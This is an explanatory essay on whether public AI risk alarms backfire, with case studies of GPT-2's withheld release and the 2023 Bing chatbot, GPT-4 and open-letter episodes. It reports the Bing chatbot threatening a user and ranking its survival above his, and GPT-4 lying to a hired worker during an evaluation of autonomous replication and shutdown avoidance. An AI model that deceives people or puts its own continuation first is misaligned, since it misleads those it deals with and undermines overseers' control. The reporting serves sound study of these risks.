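# Unintended effects of alarming AI risk demonstrations on investment and policy focus

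## What the claim is and how it can be tested

An alarming demonstration is a public display, planned or not, of an AI model doing or enabling something harmful. For example, a company might publish a test in which its own model deceived the people running it, or journalists might see a newly launched chatbot become hostile to its users. The people who stage or publicise these displays mostly hope to encourage caution, such as slower releases, stronger safeguards or perhaps a law. Critics suspect that the displays backfire by drawing money into building stronger models, improving the reputation of the company that built the dangerous one, or leading lawmakers to work on a different problem from the one shown.

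These claims are separate and need separate evidence. None of them implies that the hoped-for effect is missing. People do sometimes change their minds after a scare. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from 2023, reported that two well-known sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, had grown more worried around the time that Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards its users. Marcus was bothered largely by how hastily OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products, which pushed Google to hurry as well. An episode that makes a commentator more cautious could therefore also lead a rival company to take less care.

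### Four kinds of alarm

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the conditions for testing whether a model will misbehave, so a sceptic can always reply that the setting was contrived. A company's disclosure concerns its own model, and often only the company holds the full evidence. The company also chooses the date, often the day it releases the model, which makes the disclosure's effect harder to measure. Accidents in public, where ordinary users run into the behaviour, are better for testing the claim because nobody chooses when they happen.

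A bare warning, such as an open letter, a book or an interview, describes a risk without demonstrating it, which makes it a useful comparison. If bare warnings affect investment and laws about as much as demonstrations do, then showing the risk is probably not what causes the effect.

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Demonstrating a jailbreak therefore shows that a safeguard is weak, but not necessarily that the model is capable. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It can adapt a model to a law firm's paperwork, but it can also remove safety training. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine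 its behaviour), so its maker cannot recall the copies.

Risks also differ in who does the harm. Misuse is harm done by a person using an AI model as a tool, while loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A law against one may do very little about the other.

### When danger looks like power

Capability investment is money spent on building stronger AI models, including chips, data centres and shares in AI companies. The argument that alarm increases it is roughly as follows. Many of the harms that frighten people are difficult to carry out. A model that can break into a bank's network has to be good at programming, a skill that is worth money to employers. A warning about the model is therefore also a capability signal, from which investors and rivals learn how powerful the model is. Investors find a result that seems to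 embarrass the company more believable than its boasts, so they raise their estimate of what the model could earn. Rival companies conclude that they are further behind than they thought, and spend to catch up.

Every step in this mechanism can fail. A chatbot that insults people hasn't shown a skill anyone would pay for, and an investor who already thought the model was strong has no reason to revise that estimate. If the mechanism is real, investment should rise after demonstrations of skill and stay flat or fall after demonstrations of sloppiness, a prediction that can be checked against the cases.

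*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an attention hazard as a risk that comes merely from drawing attention to some potent idea or data, even when these are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods to search through, and experts who concentrate their public worry on one of them shorten that search. Applied to AI, the argument is that people with capital or talent are also searching, and an alarm can show them where to look.

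Bostrom's category of "idea hazard" fits AI demonstrations at least as well as "attention hazard" does. An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates a risk even without the details. Sometimes just proving that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that somebody will replicate it. Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. A company that announces it is withholding a model for safety reasons runs this risk. But Bostrom only catalogues these hazards, expressly leaving aside how common or serious they are, and would like to believe that studying grave risks reduces them on balance. Calling a demonstration an attention hazard therefore identifies only a possible harm, and evidence that it occurs has to come from elsewhere.

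The best-known testimony comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reprinted the message with Altman's reasons: Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The DeepMind claim has some support, since The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

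I would be a mistake to rest much on this.

Altman was answering a critic who had been blaming people like Altman for the coming end of the human race, and the remark sounds like a taunt. More importantly, Yudkowsky had no dangerous model to show. His warnings reached a handful of future founders when the field was small. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 forum post, tried to generalise from the remark. It suggested that engineers who hear about doom may find the problem irresistible or the race inevitable, and that funders may see a huge opportunity. Several commenters were unconvinced. One doubted that OpenAI had made much difference to progress, compared with what would have happened without it, and thought that profit and status would now draw people in anyway.

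Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads claims that a technology is very powerful. As *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the argument, critics often hype the technologies they attack to inflate the dangers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to predictions of AI doom.

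Criti-hype and the capability signal rest on different assumptions about whether the alarm is accurate. In criti-hype, as Vinsel describes it, a critic repeats a false or inflated boast, and investors who act on it misdirect their money. A capability signal can be accurate. If the model really did break into the network, investors are right to conclude that it is strong, and the problem is that this correct conclusion attracts investment. To tell which description fits a case, one has to check whether the model could do what was claimed.

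### What a disclosure does for the company that makes it

A company that publishes a frightening result about its own model also reveals something about itself. Bostrom calls the general risk a signalling hazard, in which people draw conclusions from the fact that someone sent a message as well as from its content. They may conclude that the company is careful, because it ran the test and published a result it could have withheld, or that it is reckless, because it built the model and is now selling it.

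Customers and officials cannot see inside AI companies, so they judge each company by its conduct and by comparison with its rivals. A rival that published nothing may seem to have either a clean record or something to hide. When outsiders test only one company's model and it performs badly, its untested competitors can gain, although their models might have done just as badly. A good reputation can bring a company contracts, recruits and a role in discussions when officials draft rules. That role leads critics to speak of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to gain an advantage over its competitors.

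The claim does not depend on companies intending these effects, because a company can gain standing even from a sincere warning. Whether companies' warnings are marketing is a separate question about motive, which was still disputed in the autumn of 2026.

### The part of the problem that an agency can handle

Policy displacement occurs when a rule prompted by one problem mainly addresses another. Suppose a demonstration shows an AI system resisting its operators. Lawmakers want to respond, but no existing agency is responsible for that problem. Existing agencies handle discrimination, consumer fraud, exports and computer crime, and each has its own staff, statutes and precedents. Officials write a rule about the part of the problem that fits what they already do. The public sees that somebody has acted, and the pressure to address the rest subsides.

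*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) studies how the United States regulates AI products that attempt impossible tasks, such as reading a person's sexuality from their face. One of its examples is the guidance on hiring software that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 2023. The guidance dealt only with whether the software was biased and skipped the prior question of whether it predicted what it was supposed to predict. The discrimination law that the commission enforces already covers that question, so a narrow legal remit can't fully explain the omission. The agency seems to have addressed the familiar part of the problem even though its powers reached further.

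The same study connects displacement with criti-hype. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That worry might lead to a ban on the technology at protests. Such a ban would leave job applicants and criminal suspects unprotected, and it would lend support to the manufacturers' claim that the product works. But campaigners can also correct a law's focus. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, and advocates got later versions to address the harms that emotion recognition was already causing.

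Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect this kind of problem. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines a terrorist who jailbreaks an AI model and uses it to help make a biological weapon. The AI companies respond either that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences, or that the jailbreak worked only because the model was not smart enough to detect it, so they must build a smarter one. A rule against misuse would not count as displacement here, since misuse is what happened. But a demonstration is most persuasive about the danger it shows, and a disaster caused by a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of displacement is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included toppling the largely unrelated government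 of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They would welcome something similar for AI, with prepared politicians using a minor accident to win a ban on superintelligence.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that plan. They point out that people can disagree about what an accident means, and that if a malfunctioning system kills a few people, those who profit from AI may present the malfunction as a technical glitch they can fix.

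### The case for showing people anyway

Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested what AI models could do. Christiano accepts that information about capabilities attracts investment but thinks people should share it anyway. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano estimates that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, but calls this "a wild guess".

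Spending money early uses up the easy gains and makes later progress harder. A laboratory that buys all the available chips this year gets a quick boost, but to get another it has to wait for somebody to build more chips, and eventually more factories. Christiano guesses that, for software that lets language models act as agents, speeding progress up by one day now slows it by half a day later, though he would consider anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day. He also estimates that a later day is worth about twice as much, because researchers will be studying systems closer to the dangerous ones. On those numbers, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, so the acceleration does no net harm, and if later days are worth more than double, it is a net gain. Christiano's own conclusion is more guarded, in that he is ambivalent about whether extra investment now is good or bad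 overall, and believes it does harm, though much less than people fear.

Christiano also expects information about capabilities to matter more for policy than for investment, because the people advancing AI fastest already work with the models and know what they can do, while outsiders know much less. Those developers are already short of chips and trained staff, so a little more enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

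That expectation is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because it assumes that officials who learn of a danger will do something about that danger. If policy displacement is common, the benefit shrinks but the harm doesn't. Christiano is also defending accurate measurement, which includes reporting what models can't do, so his defence only partly applies to a single frightening episode that everyone remembers.

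### Why timing proves little

The usual evidence for a backfire is that investment rose after an alarm, which is weak evidence because AI spending rose through most of the period from 2019 to 2026. Practically any event in those years preceded a rise. A stronger model can also frighten people and attract investors independently. Even the forum post that built on Altman's remark notes that Yudkowsky got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had made large advances.

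Testing whether an alarm affected investment or policy requires estimating what would have happened if the same model had appeared in the same week and nobody had raised an alarm. Nobody can observe that, but there is indirect evidence. The case for an effect is weaker if investors were already negotiating the funding round, if the bill already existed in draft, or if a comparable company unaffected by the alarm raised just as much money. Participants sometimes explain their reasons, though they tend to choose reasons that flatter them.

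For companies with traded shares there is a more formal method, the event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account. A return is the percentage change in the value of a share, and the quantity of interest is the part of it that the general movement of the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the most common version, the expected return is α + β × (market return), where β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market and α is its average return when the market is flat. The analyst estimates both from an earlier period of trading, for example the 120 days before the event, and excludes the event so that it doesn't distort the estimate of normal returns.

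A hypothetical chipmaker has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, meaning its shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day of an alarm, the market rises by 2 per cent and the shares rise by 5 per cent. The expected return is 1.5 × 2 = 3 per cent, so the abnormal return is 5 − 3 = 2 per cent. Attributing the full 5 per cent to the alarm would wrongly include the 3 per cent expected from the market's rise. Even the remaining 2 per cent may be noise if the shares typically differ from their expected return by 2.5 per cent on an uneventful day.

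*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) says that the event date must be the day the market first learns the news, and that the event window must be as short as possible. If a newspaper obtained the story a week before the official announcement, the price may have moved then, and the announcement will seem to have had no effect. A longer window would include the leak, but also everything else that happened that week.

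An abnormal return measures how far a price strayed from a benchmark, and the handbook chapter *Event Studies* stresses that attributing it to an event requires further assumptions. For AI, the doubtful assumption is that nothing else important happened at the same time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Over the three trading days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 per cent on average, after allowing for the market. The gap was about 0.3 per cent around 36 releases by other developers. So when a company releases a model and publishes alarming tests of it on the same day, one would expect AI shares to rise even without the tests.

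Pooling many alarms helps with such coincidences, and *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found no reliable sign that American share returns reflect exposure to news about AI misuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of many of these alarms, had no publicly traded shares for most of the period. Event studies can measure the effect on them only indirectly, through the share prices of chipmakers, cloud providers and large shareholders. Their funding came in rounds that took weeks or months to negotiate, so there is no single day on which to look for a jump. The evidence has to come from comparing the valuation under discussion before an alarm with the one investors agreed to afterwards.

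## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence, often for several coherent paragraphs. It published sample texts, a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

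GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. The demonstration was harmless. One sample was a news story about unicorns that spoke English. OpenAI predicted that the model's fluency could cause harm, but readers had to imagine what a propagandist could do with it.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had picked the samples by hand, that getting a good one took a few tries, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. They called the decision to withhold the model an experiment, said they weren't sure it was right, and admitted that some other researchers could build the same thing. They hoped to limit how many groups did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

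### Nine months of partial releases

By May OpenAI had replaced the refusal with a "staged release", publishing larger versions as it learned how people used the smaller ones. Other groups were building similar models at the same time.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced GROVER, a similar model, and held back the large versions |
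| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of GPT-2 and decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million parameters | Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters; two students at Brown University released a full-size copy |
| October | | Google released T5, with 11 billion parameters |
| 5 November | The full 1.5 billion parameters | |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but nobody doing it. The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

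The researchers thought media attention had prompted this discussion. If so, it is a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because the warning made some ill-intentioned people curious, though apparently none could act on it. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI, so they were assessing their employer's decision. The researchers also conceded that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

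The evidence that the model could write convincing fakes was better. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described a Cornell University experiment in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, much as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had therefore been right about the model's abilities, but as far as anyone could tell, the misuse it feared had not happened by November. Criti-hype only partly describes this case, because the model could do what OpenAI had warned it could.

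### Two complaints from researchers

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so their stories appeared together. Cockburn's report in The Independent (2019) ran under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which was stronger than what OpenAI had said. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI's representatives said they weren't sure whether the model was dangerous. They were also more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

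Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the model's text astoundingly humanlike but still called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought.

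The other complaint was about access. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, pointed out that journalists had seen results from the large model early, while no researcher Gardner knew of had. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, an online AI magazine, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that if laboratories stop releasing their work, nobody will be able to expose a false claim, though Zhang did not doubt OpenAI's claim in this case. Zhang also thought openness was safer, because forgeries lose most of their power once the public knows how easy they are to make, as happened with doctored photographs. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

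The complaints are slightly in tension, since researchers lose little by being denied an unremarkable model. But the lack of access also made it hard to tell whether the model was remarkable. For the first six months, most outsiders who suspected hype could test only the smaller versions. As Bostrom points out about concealment, people who can't examine a secret may overestimate it.

### Whether the warning sped up imitation

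Leahy meant to publish the copy but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. The copy was also poor. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* compares it with GPT-2 on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored under 9 and Leahy's model scored 109, although Leahy had used at least as much computing hardware. Leahy suspected that the copy wrote no better than the smallest version OpenAI had already released.

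Two master's students at Brown had more success. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair, who had no experience in language modelling, had built a model that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They adapted GROVER's published code and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. They said they took on the project partly because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, and they wanted to show how easily others could replicate it. In a follow-up that month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

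Withholding the model provoked at least one public copy, but if OpenAI had released everything in February, everyone would have had the original six months before the Brown copy appeared. A fairer comparison is with a laboratory that publishes the same paper, keeps the model and issues no warning. The paper showed that a larger model of the same design performed better, and it predicted further gains from more computing power. Nvidia and Google had the hardware to act on those findings and could have done so without the warning. The warning may have motivated a few people to copy GPT-2, but there is little sign that it influenced the companies building the largest models.

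### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the original non-profit. The company could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion on 22 July. Judged by the dates alone, withholding GPT-2 seems to have backfired by attracting investment.

The publicity can't have been the origin of the for-profit company, because OpenAI's founders had been arguing over such a structure since 2017. When Microsoft invested, the two companies said they would build supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft would become the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* likewise attributes OpenAI's fundraising from Microsoft to its need for computing power.

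Some of Microsoft's private reasoning about OpenAI later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott feared that Microsoft was years behind its competitors in training large models. For example, Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. A rival's skill therefore helped to persuade Microsoft to invest, but Google had published BERT without any warning of danger, and the model had frightened hardly anyone.

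GPT-2 may well have helped OpenAI's case, since it was good evidence that the laboratory could build strong language models. But an investor putting in $1 billion could ask to see the model, and had less need than a newspaper reader to infer its strength from a warning. Share prices can't settle the question either, because Microsoft was worth about a trillion dollars and the effect of even a very promising stake would have been too small to distinguish from daily price movements. Some critics who think that hype brought in OpenAI's early money mean a different kind of hype. In the podcast episode *AGI Funny Business (Model)*, Bender and Hanna (2024) connect the hype with the promise that AI itself would someday work out how to turn a profit.

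The link between withholding a model and making money was clearer in 2020, when OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next model, only through a paid service and cited safety as the reason. An essay in Reboot called this a lucrative decision that helped make OpenAI the leading brand in the field. OpenAI had set an example with GPT-2 of withholding a model for safety, and a company that sells access also has a commercial reason to withhold its models.

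Altman also saw a commercial reason to release models openly. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the Musk v. Altman court case, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

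### Effects on publication and law

OpenAI's decision started the debate about publication that it had wanted. GROVER's developers also adopted a staged release. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and Salesforce published an analysis of the ethical implications alongside its own model. OpenAI agreed to share unreleased versions of GPT-2 with four research institutions and began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association.

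Some people approved of the intention but doubted that GPT-2 needed such treatment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the process was thoughtful but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, though it might set a useful precedent. Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed research on detecting fake text more than it slowed replication.

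Staged release continued after the argument about GPT-2 ended. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that independent auditors examine models during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing theirs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a staged release that failed. In 2022, Stability AI first gave people access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, without letting them download it, and the model leaked 12 days later.

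Lawmakers did much less. OpenAI had asked governments to monitor the spread and capabilities of AI more systematically, and had suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse. In June 2019 it testified to Congress about synthetic media, including text. But the main concern was faked video, and the episode appears to have led to no American law on text generators. California's October 2019 law against deceptive election media covered images, audio and video. This is weak evidence of policy displacement, because politicians were worried about faked video before GPT-2 appeared.

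### Later verdicts

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later joined Anthropic and looked back at the decision in 2024. In extracts published in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark stands by the request for government monitoring but compares predicting AI risks to timing a financial market, where one can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark also warns against using imagined future risks to justify giving governments new powers, because governments rarely give such powers back.

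Withholding the model could only have delayed the spread of similar ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, calculated in January 2026 that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019.

OpenAI came to treat the episode as a false alarm. In *Our principles* (2026), published in the same month that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". But he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. OpenAI thus made its decision to withhold a model part of its argument for releasing models. The lack of observed misuse supports Altman's judgement of the outcome, but it doesn't show that the nine-month delay was unreasonable when nobody knew what would happen.

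Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, had objected to a similar account a year earlier. An OpenAI post from March 2025 presented GPT-2 as an example of caution out of proportion to the model's power. Brundage replied that the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He feared that the new account would set a burden of proof under which the company keeps releasing models unless people raising concerns have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

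## Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of a hypothetical harm. Four years later, Microsoft released a chatbot built on a far stronger OpenAI model, and within days it was threatening some users and professing love to others.

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing search engine's chatbot on 7 February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he then asked what it thought of him, it called him a threat and wrote that it would probably put its own survival before his. On 16 February Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he didn't love his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges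 per conversation.

Nobody had staged the Bing chatbot's behaviour, and it revealed no marketable skill, so under the capability-signal argument it should not have raised investment. Microsoft's shares fell by about 4 per cent over 16 and 17 February, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by a little under 2 per cent. A gap of that size over two days could easily be noise. Investors had reacted much more strongly on 8 February, when Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value after its chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. They seem to have cared more about whether Google was falling behind than about how a chatbot treated people.

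### What GPT-4 did to a hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing's chatbot had been running on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a long account of the model's dangers. In one test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's organisation, examined whether GPT-4 could keep itself going without human help by earning money, setting up copies of itself and avoiding shutdown. ARC connected early versions of the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The model failed, and OpenAI called it "ineffective" at replicating autonomously, but cautioned that ARC had been unable to fine-tune it and had not tested the final version.

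OpenAI illustrated the test with a few lines from one exchange. The model had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should conceal that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

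The testers later published most of the transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, noting that the excerpt had attracted more attention than they expected. People helped the model far more than the excerpt suggests. Researchers had told it to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had given it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the web browser by hand, following commands the model typed. The worker opened the account without asking awkward questions.

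Then the model tried to log in to the new account and encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back for help. The worker solved one puzzle and asked about robots only when a second appeared. After receiving the second solution, the model left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

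GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Nobody had told it to deceive the worker at that point, although the researchers had already given it a false identity. It could identify that an honest answer might hinder its task and produce a plausible alternative. But the researchers came up with the ideas of hiring a person and going back to the worker, and the model never gained access to the account.

Some press coverage made the test sound more dramatic than it was. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* described the model as posing as a blind worker on the site, when it was the customer. The Spectator Australia said it lied "to protect itself", though nothing was threatening it. Futurism erred in the other direction, reporting that the testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot, when those words came from the model's own reasoning. Vice was more restrained and treated the exchange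 as a glimpse of how developers test models before release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* lists the test as a case of harm from AI and names OpenAI and the worker as the injured parties. Years later, the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quoted an account that ranks the episode as "maybe most frightening" among GPT-4's risky behaviours.

The same blogger argues in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that a fair researcher would have stopped once the model had trouble logging in. That seems too harsh, since the testers were exploring what slightly better models might do. The complaint about presentation is stronger, because readers of OpenAI's excerpt could not tell how much help the model had received.

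### Two warnings without a demonstration

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Elon Musk and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory announced a pause.

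On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, so the heads of three leading laboratories were warning the public about their own line of work. Both documents warned of risks without demonstrating them. Readers who found them alarming were relying on the signatories' authority or on what they had already seen chatbots do.

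### Where the money went

| 2023 | Alarm | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| February | Bing's chatbot threatens users | Newspapers report that Google has put about $300 million into Anthropic |
| March | GPT-4 test; pause letter | Musk registers a company called X.AI |
| May | Extinction statement | Anthropic raises $450 million |
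| June | | Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion; Cohere raises $270 million |
| July | | Musk launches xAI |
| September | | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
| October | | Google reportedly agrees to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic |

Microsoft's commitment, the largest of the year, came before any of the alarms. It followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers declared an internal emergency over ChatGPT in December, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Nothing about the product was frightening as a demonstration of AI risk. People used it for homework and emails, and its popularity was evidence of demand, which a warning can't provide.

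The coincidences of timing are misleading. For example, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models, was briefly worth $1 trillion for the first time on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement. The cause was a sales forecast Nvidia had issued six days earlier, which was about 50 per cent higher than analysts had expected.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian language model developer Cohere, publicly dismissed talk of extinction as an absurd use of people's time. Cohere raised its $270 million in the same month, so investors evidently did not need a founder to fear the technology before they would fund it.

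OpenAI itself had worried that publicity could speed up the race. Before releasing GPT-4, it recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how different ways of launching the model would affect what it called acceleration risk. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says they predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter communications strategy than the one used for GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that keeping quiet has limited effect when anyone can try the new abilities. The forecast gives some support to the idea of a capability signal, but it concerned publicity of every kind. OpenAI's caveat also applies to alarms, since anyone who wanted to know how strong GPT-4 was could pay $20 a month to try it.

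Musk registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the open letter asking for a pause appeared. This weakens what looks like the best case for a backfire, in which he signed the letter and then started a competitor. At the company's launch in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build an AI of his own. Fear may well have been part of his motive, but he had held that fear for a decade, and it had also led him to help found OpenAI. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* had pointed to this pattern, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's new venture as the actual evidence that doom-mongering drives progress, and asking whether there was anything else on that scale. The pattern is real, but it concerns a few founders with long-standing beliefs that neither the Bing episode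 nor the letter created.

Amazon had a more ordinary reason to invest. Its main rivals in renting out computing power, Microsoft and Google, both had strong language models to offer customers. Under the deal, Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's data centres and chips. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably helped it with business customers, but TechCrunch reported that it pitched investors that spring on capability, arguing that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

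*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes one of its own authors making a broader claim, that talk of existential risk in wealthy countries intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. That could be true of the general mood, but the deals of 2023 do little to support it, because ChatGPT's success explains most of them.

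### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". That again suggests ChatGPT was the main cause. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened with a demonstration of his own, a recording in which a clone of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. He then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Later in the session (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024), he read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat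 to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, a clear example of a lawmaker turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one.

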